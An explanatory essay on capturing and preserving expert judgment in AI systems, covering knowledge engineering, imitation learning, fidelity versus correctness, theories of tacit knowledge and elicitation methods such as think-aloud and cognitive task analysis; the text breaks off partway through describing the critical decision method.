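# Preserving expert judgment in AI systems after the expert is gone

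## The problem and its basic terms

Preserving expert judgment in AI systems means trying to build programs that decide cases as a particular skilled person would, and that keep doing so after the person has retired, changed jobs or died. Expert judgment here means a skilled person's decision about a case that no agreed procedure settles, such as whether a faint shadow on a scan deserves a biopsy, whether a batch of metal is fit to pour, or what to say to a child who has just got a sum wrong. Where an agreed procedure exists, a programmer can copy it from the manual, and hardly anyone depends on the expert.

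Knowledge that someone built up over decades tends to leave with them, a loss known as "corporate amnesia", as Cho, Funk and colleagues note in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). They add that interviewing experts and writing up the results takes so much labour that an organisation can do it for only a small portion of its expertise, and that the write-up may be out of date by the time it circulates. Hitachi, the Japanese industrial group, is preparing for its veterans' retirement by exploring ways to let other employees experience past failures in simulation, according to Nikkei Asia's *Hitachi to use generative AI to pass expert skills to next generation*. Sharma (2026), in *AI will infiltrate the industrial workforce in 2026*, warns of a wave of retirements in power grids, factories and supply chains, though Sharma runs a company that sells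 industrial AI and so has a commercial interest in the warning. A program that captures an expert's judgment can also be useful before the expert leaves, because it can guide a novice or serve ten plants at once while the expert works in one of them.

Asking experts to write everything down before they go works only in part, because some of the knowledge they use is tacit. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person has not put into words and perhaps cannot, for reasons that depend on the kind of tacit knowledge. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, an account of early systems from his group at Stanford, Feigenbaum (1977) held that experts keep much of their knowledge private without meaning to, because the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". He thought that a second person could uncover this knowledge by patient analysis, provided the two worked through many specific problems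 rather than talking in generalities.

### Elicitation, encoding and checking

That second person is the knowledge engineer, who questions the expert and builds the system. The job has three steps. Elicitation is drawing out what the expert knows, by interview, observation or set tasks. Encoding is putting the result into a form a machine can apply. Checking is testing whether the machine decides as the expert would. Descriptions of the older methods often stop at the first two steps; Cho and colleagues, for instance, describe an elicitation stage and a representation stage. Checking is still needed because two rules may combine to give advice that neither person intended, even if the expert described every rule honestly and the engineer entered every rule accurately.

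MYCIN was a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by its builders, describes their routine for revising its rules. The expert tells the engineer which rules to add or modify. The engineer changes the program, reruns old cases to check whether anything has broken, and takes any problems back to the expert. The expert then tries new cases until something goes wrong, and the cycle starts again. It ends when a substantial number of new cases have run without trouble. An organisation that loses the expert therefore loses both the source of the rules and the person who decides when they are good enough.

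Feigenbaum gives figures for a small and unusually quick instance. PUFF was a program for interpreting lung tests, in which a patient breathes into a tube and an instrument measures volumes and rates of flow. Working closely with one lung physiologist, the engineers used 100 carefully chosen cases to extract 55 if-then rules, which no medical textbook of the time contained. One of them concludes that there is strongly suggestive evidence of emphysema (0.9 on a scale that ends at 1) if four conditions hold:

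- obstruction of the airways is at least mild;
- the defect in the passage of gas from the lungs into the blood is at least mild;
- total lung capacity is at least 110% of the predicted value;
- the share of air that stays in the lungs after breathing out is at least 10 points above prediction.

The gaps and inconsistencies that emerged sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated the physiologist. To test PUFF, the team ran it on 150 cases not used in the elicitation and compared its interpretations with the expert's. Agreement ranged from about 90% to 100%, depending on the disease and on how closely the two had to match on severity. The whole process took less than 50 hours of interaction with the expert.

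### Rules, recordings and language models

PUFF is an expert system, a program that applies stored expert knowledge, usually if-then rules, to cases. The two main parts of an expert system are the knowledge base, which holds the rules, and a general-purpose inference engine, which works out which rules apply to a case and links their conclusions. Because these parts are separate, PUFF's engineers could take MYCIN, remove its rules about infectious diseases, and use what remained as the engine for their rules about lungs.

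Imitation learning trains a system to act as an expert did in recorded examples, without interviewing the expert. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines it so that "the expert" may be several people or another machine. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, treats the record as a list of pairs, each containing a situation s and the action a that the expert took in it. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model π to minimise the average of L(π(s), a) over all the pairs, where L measures how far the model's action is from the expert's. The method is attractive because demonstrations contain information that people struggle to specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots. However, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that the method assumes the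 expert acted optimally, and the quantity it minimises has no term for why the expert chose a. The same is true of a much older method, the model of the judge, which is a formula fitted to an expert's past decisions to predict new ones.

A language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform tasks such as writing, translating and summarising. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside its network. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data. A prompt is an input, such as a page of text, that the model processes to produce an answer without changing its weights.

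An organisation that has an expert's case notes can therefore use them in two ways. It can fine-tune a model on the notes, but what the model learns is then spread across its weights, where nobody can look it up as they could look up a rule in PUFF. Or it can put the notes, or a list of rules distilled from them, into the prompt. Anyone can read and correct a prompt, but the model's answers may not depend on it. Cho and colleagues used prompts. They gave a model recorded conversations between tutors and pupils and had it write out the steps the expert tutors seemed to follow when making decisions.

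### Three grades of fidelity

An invented case helps in judging how good a copy any of these is. A furnace operator watches the flame over each batch and judges by colour alone, passing the batch if the flame is pale yellow and holding it back if it is dull orange. The plant buys its raw material from two suppliers, and its files hold 500 batches. All 300 from supplier A happened to burn yellow, and all 200 from supplier B happened to burn orange. Someone builds two programs from these files. One applies a colour rule (pass if the flame is yellow), and the other applies a supplier rule (pass if the supplier code is A).

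Each program matches the operator on all 500 cases. Holding back 100 files for testing would not help, because they have the same pairing of colour and supplier, and each program would score 100 out of 100. Then supplier A opens a new quarry, and its material starts to burn orange.

| Flame | Supplier | Batches on file | Operator | Colour rule | Supplier rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | A | 300 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
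| Orange | B | 200 | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Orange | A | 0 | Hold | Hold | Pass |
| Yellow | B | 0 | Pass | Pass | Hold |

Two features with two values each make four kinds of batch, and the files cover only two of them. A rule can give any answer for the other two and still match the files. So four different rules fit: the two in the table, a strict one that passes only yellow batches from A, and a lax one that passes anything that is yellow or comes from A. The number grows quickly as features are added. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 kinds of case, of which 500 files can cover at most 500, leaving at least 2 to the power 524 rules that fit every file. In practice, a learning method is biased toward some of these rules, such as simpler ones, but that bias comes from the method, not the operator.

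The problem also occurs outside toy examples. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure "underspecified" if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-back cases. The paper shows such models behaving very differently in use, with examples from medical imaging, language processing and predicting clinical risk from health records. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes a definition close to the count above, based on the number of ways to fit the data that yield different predictions on unfamiliar data.

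Fidelity to an expert has three grades. Answer agreement means that the system and the expert give the same answers on cases like those already seen. Both furnace programs have it in full. Agreement under change means that the system's answers still match the expert's when a case differs in ways the record did not cover. When the quarry changes, the colour program still agrees with the expert but the supplier program does not, because it relies on the supplier code. That code is a surface pattern, a feature that correlates with the expert's answers in the record but plays no part in the expert's reasoning. Agreement in reasons means that the system's answers depend on the same features as the expert's, used in the same way.

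A program can agree with the operator under change without agreeing in reasons. Suppose a third program ignores colour and uses a thermometer, and suppose that hot flames burn yellow and cooler ones orange, whichever quarry the material came from. This program will match the operator before and after the new quarry opens. But if salt gets into the furnace and turns a cool flame yellow, the operator, who goes by colour, would pass the batch, and the thermometer program would hold it back. Agreement under change covers only the changes that somebody has tried, whereas agreement in reasons should carry over to changes that nobody thought of. Agreement in reasons is also much harder to show, because real files don't include what this example stipulates, namely what the operator looks at.

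Not everyone has thought the strictest grade worth the effort. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter by MYCIN's builders, acknowledges that some designers do not mind how a program reaches its decisions so long as the advice is appropriate, and says that MYCIN itself was not a formal simulation of how doctors solve problems. That position is sensible as long as new cases resemble old ones. But the chapter also reports a growing suspicion that expert-level performance may require closer attention to how experts work. *Physical AI* similarly warns that in imitation learning, a low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success in use, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the system will meet.

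### Fidelity and correctness

A system's fidelity to a person is different from its correctness, which depends on whether its answers match the facts of the case. In the salted flame example, if heat is what matters for the metal, the operator passes a bad batch, and the colour program passes it too because it copies the operator faithfully. The thermometer program correctly rejects the batch, but its answer is unfaithful to the operator, who passed it.

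MYCIN's builders considered two standards for testing their program, what eventually turns out to be the correct answer and what a human expert says when given the same information. They found the first unworkable in their field. MYCIN might recommend a treatment that covers the four likeliest bacteria, and the laboratory might then grow a rare fifth that no specialist expected. Patients also sometimes die despite the best available treatment or recover despite a poor one. So the team counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even where both later proved wrong. But in the team's study of meningitis cases, two specialists chosen at random could be expected to disagree about four times in ten on whether a recommended treatment was acceptable, so fidelity to expert judgment has to mean fidelity to a particular expert's judgment.

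When the "expert" is itself a neural network, researchers can measure fidelity and correctness separately. In knowledge distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports experiments with image classifiers in which extra training examples brought students closer to their teachers. As the match improved, the students' accuracy on test images fell in one set-up and rose slightly in another. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation in language models between a student's agreement with its teacher and the student's performance. However, the 2021 paper notes that when the teacher is much more accurate than the student, matching the teacher more closely also makes the student more accurate. The distinction between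 fidelity and correctness is therefore less urgent for a program that starts out well below the human expert than for one that is already about as good.

How can anyone establish that a system is faithful to an expert, beyond counting matching answers on filed cases, and what happens when nobody can? As long as the operator works at the plant, an engineer can bring over an orange batch from supplier A and ask. Organisations tend to build such systems because the expert is about to leave, as the Campbell Soup Company did in the 1980s with a specialist close to retirement. Once the operator has gone, the colour program and the supplier program may give different answers about a real batch, and the 500 files support both equally. The plant can still wait to see whether the metal cracks, which is evidence about which program was right but does not establish what the operator would have said.

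## Which expert knowledge resists being put into words

An engineer who reached the furnace operator in time could have asked what to look for, and the answer "the colour of the flame" would have shown which program was the faithful copy. Many experts cannot give such an answer. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the classic explanation in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). His first example is cycling. People who ride well cannot say how they keep their balance, and some have an entirely wrong theory of it. Similarly, almost any description of a friend's face also fits millions of strangers, yet anyone can pick the friend out at a glance. Polanyi puts medical diagnosis and insect classification in the same group, since students learn to apply the textbook's list of signs only by practising under a teacher.

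Polanyi also proposes a reason why some knowledge is hard to put into words. A person knows some things by attending to them, which he calls focal knowing, and other things by relying on them while attending elsewhere, which he calls subsidiary knowing. A batsman, for example, relies on the bat while attending to the ball, and misses the stroke if he looks at the bat. Nobody can examine a clue and rely on it at the same moment, so even willing experts are badly placed to report the clues behind their own judgments. They can still sometimes recognise what they cannot describe, as witnesses did when British police in Polanyi's day had them pick the closest matches to a remembered face from 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features. Polanyi's later book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) summarised the thesis as "we can know more than we can tell".

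### Is skill a kind of factual knowledge?

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that a skill does not consist of facts. If it did, somebody might still be able to list them even when the expert could not. Suppose that acting intelligently always required first considering a suitable proposition, such as "pass the batch if the flame is yellow". People can also consider propositions well or badly, because they can pick an irrelevant one or apply a good one at the wrong moment. To do this intelligently, they would first have to consider another proposition about which proposition to use, and before that another, so they would never act. Since people do act intelligently, some of their intelligence must lie in something other than considering propositions.

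Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that know-how is knowledge of facts. On their view, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for them to ride. Ryle's regress starts only if using such knowledge requires a separate act of considering it, and usually it doesn't. People know that turning a doorknob opens the door, and they turn it without rehearsing that thought first. A harder case is the non-cyclist who watches a cyclist and correctly thinks "that is a way for me to ride". This person seems to know the fact but still falls off. Stanley and Williamson answer that the cyclist knows it under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly, in a form that guides action. Critics suspect that this term only renames know-how.

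For anyone building a copy of an expert, the dispute matters less than one might expect. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, telling someone "that is a way to do it" teaches them very little if they lack the practical form of the knowledge. Ryle's regress, even if he is right, does not arise for a computer, because its circuits carry out an instruction without consulting another one. The regress does show that written rules leave out the judgment of when to apply them, and further rules for making that judgment would have the same gap.

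### Why knowledge stays tacit

The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, sorted tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) by what keeps it tacit.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but have not, because they keep it secret, do not realise that others lack it, or have not noticed it themselves. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives the example of an early gas laser, the TEA laser. Scientists who built one from circuit diagrams naturally stood its capacitor, which was about the size of a car battery, on the bench. The laser failed because the wire from the capacitor to the top electrode was too long, which gave it too much inductance (resistance to a sudden change in current). Scientists who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser tended to copy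 that group's habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. This kept the wire short, whether or not they knew why it mattered. The point about inductance became common written knowledge only later.

Somatic tacit knowledge stays tacit because of how human bodies and brains work. Collins's example is balancing on a bicycle. Polanyi had already worked out a rule for this in *Personal Knowledge* (1958): at a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the turn that restores balance varies inversely with the square of the speed. A rider at half the speed must therefore turn four times as sharply. Beginners are too slow to calculate this before falling, but a machine with fast enough sensors and motors could follow the rule.

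Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person acquires it by living in that community. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, where the rider has to know what a driver's glance means and which gaps are acceptable to take. These conventions differ between cities and change over time. Collins regards collective tacit knowledge as the hard case for machines.

An organisation about to lose an expert has a different task for each kind of knowledge. It may capture relational knowledge just by asking the right question before the expert leaves. For somatic knowledge, instruments may record what the expert cannot describe. Collective knowledge partly survives in the colleagues who stay, unless the whole group is retiring.

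### The argument against encoding

From Polanyi's slogan it is a short step to the conclusion that no machine can preserve an expert's judgment in full:

1. Experts cannot state part of what they know.
2. A machine can take in only what somebody states.
3. Therefore nobody can put that part of an expert's knowledge into a machine.

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Weiss (2026) holds a present-day version of this view, that an expert's written instructions to an AI never capture all of the expert's tacit knowledge. Weiss proposes that the expert keep comparing the system's answers with their own judgment and correcting the instructions, which works only while the expert is still there. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise.

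The sexing of day-old chicks seems to be strong evidence that experts can't always put what they know into words. Egg producers want to remove male chicks before spending money on feed, and professional sexers sort about 1,000 birds an hour with over 98% accuracy. Horsey (2002) notes in *The art of chicken sexing* that experts often claim to have no idea how they decide; they look at the chick's rear end and "see" that it is male or female.

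Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tested this reputation. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical area in a set of pictures. He circled a bump the size of a pinhead. The researchers noticed that the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females, and Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference. They then described this difference in an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read.

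In the experiment, 36 students and academics with no experience of chicks judged the sex of chicks in 18 pictures, half of them male, without being told which answers were right. One group then read the sheet and judged the same pictures in a new order, while another repeated the task without it. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, also judged the pictures. The set over-represented rare and difficult types, so the researchers also calculated each group's expected score if the types were as common as they are in commercial flocks.

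| Group | Correct on the 18 pictures | Expected with types at their natural frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before the sheet | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after the sheet | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

The accuracy of the 16 novices who repeated the task without the sheet fell from 59.0% to 54.1%, so practice does not explain the gain. The pattern of errors is more informative for anyone interested in copying experts. The correlation between novices' and professionals' accuracy across pictures rose from 0.21 before the sheet to 0.82 after it. Novices had begun to make the professionals' mistakes, which suggests that both groups were using the same feature.

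Much of the visual part of the skill was therefore tacit only in Collins's relational sense. Some of the sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none recalled seeing a simple diagram in training. They had learned by sexing live birds and having experts check their answers. However, the professionals reported needing two to six years to reach their best, much of it spent on very rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their novices could match professionals on the job, where handling the bird is a separate skill.

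Polanyi argued that discovering afterwards how people do something does not show that they could have told us before. He also argued that instructions succeed only through the pupil's own intelligent effort to carry them out, so the teacher has not fully defined what to do. The instruction sheet fits this description because it compares the male bump to a ball or a watermelon and leaves the reader to judge what is round enough. A student can do that in a minute, but the engineer of a rule-based program in 1987 would have had to define roundness in terms of light and dark points in an image. Whether written instructions capture a skill therefore depends partly on whether a person or a program has to use them. Some expert knowledge does resist being put into words, but experts' failure to explain what they know is poor evidence of how much.

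The premise about machines is in worse shape. It was roughly true of PUFF, which contained only the rules its engineers had entered, but a system that learns from examples can pick up a distinction that nobody has described. Recognising faces, Polanyi's own example, is now a routine case. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, describe a commercial webcam system that turns each face into a list of numbers, none of which anyone can interpret, and matches the list against stored ones. (Some of the paper's authors work for the company that makes it.)

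In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much learning from examples adds to stated criteria. They built 42 prediction tasks from 2.8 million texts and the decisions people had made about them, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or a magazine picked a story. For each task they compared three kinds of model. The first used only checks that a program can run, such as how many failing tests a piece of code fixes. The second also used a language model to judge each text by criteria stated in words, such as whether a paper compares its method with appropriate alternatives. The third was trained directly on the texts and the decisions.

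The directly trained models predicted best in every field. In mathematics, the stated criteria did not account for 8% to 26% of the predictable preference, depending on the task; in software the range was 8% to 28%. The researchers allowed for criteria they had missed by estimating how much these could be worth, based on how often the last round of searching still turned up new ones. They also tried to remove surface patterns, such as the time of day a text was posted. They claim only that several other explanations for the remaining gap fail, not that the gap is tacit knowledge. Their models also learned from the decisions of many people, often over many thousands of texts, while a single retiring expert may leave a few hundred cases.

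Without that premise, the argument no longer shows that encoding is impossible. But learning from examples at first only makes the model's answers match the expert's. If the model has acquired the expert's unspoken knowledge at all, that knowledge is still not in words, and a successor cannot read it from the model's weights.

### Bodies and situations

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI from the 1960s on, thought that stating more rules would not solve the problem. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that people see what matters in a situation because they have bodies, needs and practised skills, and are already involved in it. A program, in his view, has only separate facts, so it needs a rule to pick out the relevant ones, then another rule for when to apply the first, which is Ryle's regress again. *Mind over Machine* (1986), written with his brother Stuart, added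 an account of learning in which beginners follow rules and experts respond directly to whole situations. On this account, an expert pressed for rules goes back to the ones beginners learn.

This is too strong as a general verdict on expert systems. PUFF's rules were in no textbook, yet they closely reproduced the physiologist's interpretations. The point about the body is harder to dismiss, even for systems that learn from examples, because the examples contain only what a camera or form captured. The chick study offers some evidence. Professionals who exceed 98% accuracy on live birds scored 72% on pictures, and the rare types account for only about half of the difference. Biederman and Shiffrar guessed that the rest came from having to work from pictures, because with an ambiguous live chick a sexer varies finger pressure so that the bump swells and shrinks, which probably makes its shape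 easier to read. A program trained on photographs and the sexers' verdicts would lack some of the information behind those verdicts. Polanyi's example from medicine is percussion, in which a doctor taps the patient's body and interprets the feel and the sound together.

If engineers also recorded touch, force and movement, much of the objection would become a practical question of which instruments to install before the expert leaves. Dreyfus also argued that nothing is relevant to a machine that lacks a body and its needs. This may matter for whether a machine understands anything, but it is less clear that it matters for copying decisions, since a face-recognition system can identify people without having any needs.

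### The talk of small groups

Collins and Thorne trace the difficulty to the way expert communities pass on their standards. In an earlier study, Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor attacking the standard detector design, and asked whether they would follow it up. One physicist praised its professional finish, but they chose not to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's contributors and citations formed a closed circle, and the paper looked like one more attack on relativity, a genre they considered exhausted. Physicists acquire such standards during their training, mostly through conversation in small groups whose members trust one another. Language models learn from text and don't take part in those conversations. Collins and Thorne argue that word statistics couldn't replace the physicists' judgment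 either, because they would count against every radical new idea, good or bad, when hardly anyone has written about it yet.

The paper's experiment gives this only indirect support. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three boxes, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better to switch to the remaining one. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse. In April 2025 all 20 language models they tried advised switching, while all ten people whose answers they kept considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. They had discarded four other replies, two of them for giving no explanation. The models relied on a familiar solution, but the usefulness of a goat is common knowledge, not something only closed expert groups know. Later evidence counts against Collins and Thorne's broader claim that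 models fail once a question goes beyond what people have written. Chuma and colleagues cite a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps, that came from work with an AI model in July 2026. Collins and Thorne do leave room for machine discoveries in fields where everyone agrees on the procedures, which may include mathematics.

A companion paper, *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026), provides more direct evidence. It repeats that scientists learn what not to read through long face-to-face contact. Yet when its two physicist co-authors marked an unmodified ChatGPT 5.1 on five questions about the fine structure constant, a basic number in physics that attracts many fringe theories, they gave it between 6 and 10 out of 10. The paper's explanation is that mainstream views dominate what is online about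 technical subjects. A panel of models did worse when asked to write up an invented detection of two colliding objects. One or two noticed that the neutron star was impossibly heavy, and none noticed that the signal's frequency would be too low for the detector.

A group's unspoken standards can also leave traces in its decisions, even if nobody transcribes the conversations. Spangher and colleagues found that the gap between stated criteria and directly trained models tended to widen as more people took part in a judgment. They connect this with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, but the trained models recovered what the stated criteria missed. The objection still mostly holds where a community is discussing a question and has written little about it and made even fewer decisions. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might one day learn by listening in on such discussions, though they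 think it would need a structured apprenticeship like the one physicists receive.

### Tacit knowledge inside a language model

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies in 1990. Davies wanted something between storing a rule explicitly, as PUFF did, and merely behaving as if one followed it. A program that stored the operator's 500 verdicts one by one would behave as if it followed the colour rule, but nothing in it would correspond to the rule. Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge:

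- The system's inputs and outputs have meanings (semantic description).
- A single inner mechanism produces all the answers that fall under the rule (causal systematicity).
- The inputs that fall under the rule share a property that sets this mechanism going (syntactic structure).

In Budding's example, a network that has tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is would use one mechanism to complete every sentence about the tower's location, however it is phrased. An experimenter can test for this by interfering with the mechanism. All the completions change if they share it, but only one changes if the network has memorised each sentence separately.

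Davies himself denied that neural networks could qualify. A network's internal pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from its pattern in "a cup of coffee", so the inputs share no property. Budding relaxes the condition. Language models represent words of similar meaning by similar lists of numbers, and for Budding, it is enough if this similarity leads to the same processing. As evidence, Budding cites Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited an early language model, GPT-J, to associate the Eiffel Tower with Rome. The edit mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes affected other facts or failed to carry over, and Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether the original method had found where the fact is stored.

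Budding and Collins contradict each other less than their shared use of the word "tacit" suggests. Davies's definition concerns how a system holds a rule, while Collins's concerns why people have not stated it. A model could tacitly hold, in Davies's sense, thousands of facts that are in every guidebook, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and still lack everything that physicists tell one another only in conversation. Budding's account does offer a way to look for a rule inside a system even if nobody can put that rule into words. Interfering with a model trained to copy the furnace operator could show whether the model relies on the flame or on the supplier code, but it would not show which of them the operator relied on.

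## What experts can report and how interviewers draw out more

An engineer would normally find out what the furnace operator relies on by asking, but the answer helps only if people know how they make decisions.

### Do people know why they decide?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often do not know what influenced their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and then did a task that included naming a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the average frequency of related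 answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Almost all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers in other ways, for instance by saying that their mother used Tide.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When somebody got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most people then quickly tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even when he pressed them. Everyone who had earlier seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, credited that instead.

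Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer "why" questions from a theory about what would plausibly cause the choice, and are right when the theory fits. The furnace operator might say "the colour" because everybody at the plant believes that colour matters. But Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, and a shopper comparing identical stockings has no good reason for preferring one pair.

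Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what the interviewer asks for and when. On their model, people can report what is in their short-term memory, which is roughly whatever they are attending to. They can do this directly when they think aloud during a task or answer a specific question immediately afterwards. When they have to explain or generalise, they must infer the answer and may get it wrong. In many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, participants had to make such inferences. Some, for example, had to say how they would have reacted under different conditions, which they could not remember because it had never happened. Reports of current intentions are much more accurate. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408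 trials.

This defence applies better to beginners than to experts, because frequent repetition makes a mental step automatic, and people report automatic steps less often and less fully. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment by Dean and Martin in which people learned word pairs using links from earlier lists. Most reported using such links, but a group that practised for ten extra rounds reported them significantly less often. A chick sexer, who has had millions of rounds of practice, probably leaves out automatic steps too. A think-aloud record is therefore fairly good evidence that the expert considered what it contains, but the expert may also have considered things it omits.

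Newer evidence suggests that people have more insight into their own judgments than Nisbett and Wilson concluded. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. Participants then rated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers separately estimated the weights from the choices. For the average participant, the two sets of weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for homes. Other people saw all of a participant's choices and earned a bonus for guessing the weights accurately, but their average correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films.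 Participants therefore seem to have known something about their weights that they could not have inferred from their choices alone.

About half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. A bigger obstacle to applying the result to experts is that the researchers supplied the list of attributes, so participants had to say how much each one mattered but didn't have to notice or name it. Nobody would have listed the bump that chick sexers rely on before someone had looked for it. Asking experts to weigh known features is therefore more promising than asking them to identify the features. Participants were also expressing their own tastes after 100 choices, rather than using a skill that decades of practice had made automatic.

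### What surgeons leave out when they teach

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) measured more directly how much experts omit. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, they filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching junior doctors to perform a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three were known as outstanding teachers. The researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, and afterwards asked them to recall the procedure again and add anything they had missed. One researcher then went through the film with each surgeon, asking about the thinking behind each part. This is a form of cognitive task analysis, a general name for methods of finding the decisions behind what a person visibly does.

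The researchers used these interviews to compile a checklist of 26 essential steps and a second list of decision points, such as judging how hard one can push without causing harm. Then they scored what each surgeon had said while teaching. Surgeons got credit for "what to do" if they mentioned a step, and for "how to do it" only if they explained how.

| Surgeon | Steps: what to do | Steps: how to do it | Decision points |
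|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

These percentages depend on what counts as a complete list. Sullivan and colleagues found no accepted standard for the procedure, so they built their lists from interviews with the same three surgeons, and a single analyst did the work. If all three surgeons also forgot a step in the interviews, it is missing from the checklist, and the true rate of omission is higher than the table shows. The reported rate could also be too high, because surgeon B may have lost marks for a step that only surgeon A considers essential and that B doesn't perform. The length of the list of decisions is also uncertain, since the paper gives it as 14 in one place and 16 in another.

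*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) improves on this design. It examines cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. Three surgeons taught the operation on film, and the researchers recruited three more to help establish a "gold standard" of 46 items. While teaching, the first three left out on average 71% of the 14 points of clinical knowledge, 51% of the 27 actions and 73% of the 5 decisions. They explained how to perform only 13% of the actions.

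The researchers also measured how much an interviewer can recover. When asked simply to recall the procedure, the surgeons described 44% of the 46 items. With the interviewer's prompts, they reached 66%. A third of the list was still missing, and the list itself came from what surgeons said in interviews. A camera could supply some of the missing actions but not the missing decisions, because a film shows that a surgeon's hands stopped without showing why.

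### Four ways to draw out more

Ordinary interviews are cheap and quick, but Patel and Shortliffe (2014) caution in *Human-Intensive Techniques* that interviews collect experts' opinions about their own thinking, which may not match what they do. They say most knowledge engineers would rather watch experts at work. (Shortliffe was the main builder of MYCIN.) In *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues divide the methods into studying familiar tasks, interviewing experts in various ways, and setting contrived tasks that reveal an expert's reasoning without asking about it directly.

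Thinking aloud suits familiar tasks. The interviewer gives the expert a case, asks them to say whatever comes to mind as they work through it, without explaining it, and speaks only if the expert falls silent. An analyst transcribes the recording, splits it into single ideas and maps which finding led to which hypothesis. Patel and Shortliffe show such a map for a psychiatrist reasoning about a heart patient, a case outside the psychiatrist's specialty. In the map, the patient's blood pressure is both high and low, a contradiction that a listener might easily miss.

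The method is good at capturing the order in which an expert considers things. It works less well on routine cases, as Ericsson and Simon's account predicts. Patel and Shortliffe cite a study in which expert doctors said so little about a routine case that the researchers could hardly characterise their reasoning. Later researchers responded by adding specific questions. Another remedy is to record what the expert does as well as what the expert says. NDMA's *CTA in E/Affect* (2023), a collection of success stories from an association of practitioners who use and promote such methods, gives an example. Researchers observed two expert users of handheld landmine detectors, analysed their behaviour and running commentary, and built a training course on the results. Soldiers found about 15% to 17% of the mines before the course and 87% after 15 hours. Practice of any kind would probably have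 produced some of that gain.

The critical decision method is an interview about one real incident. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it in the 1980s, largely through work with fire commanders. It goes over the same incident several times:

1. The expert chooses an incident in which skill made a difference and tells the story without interruption.
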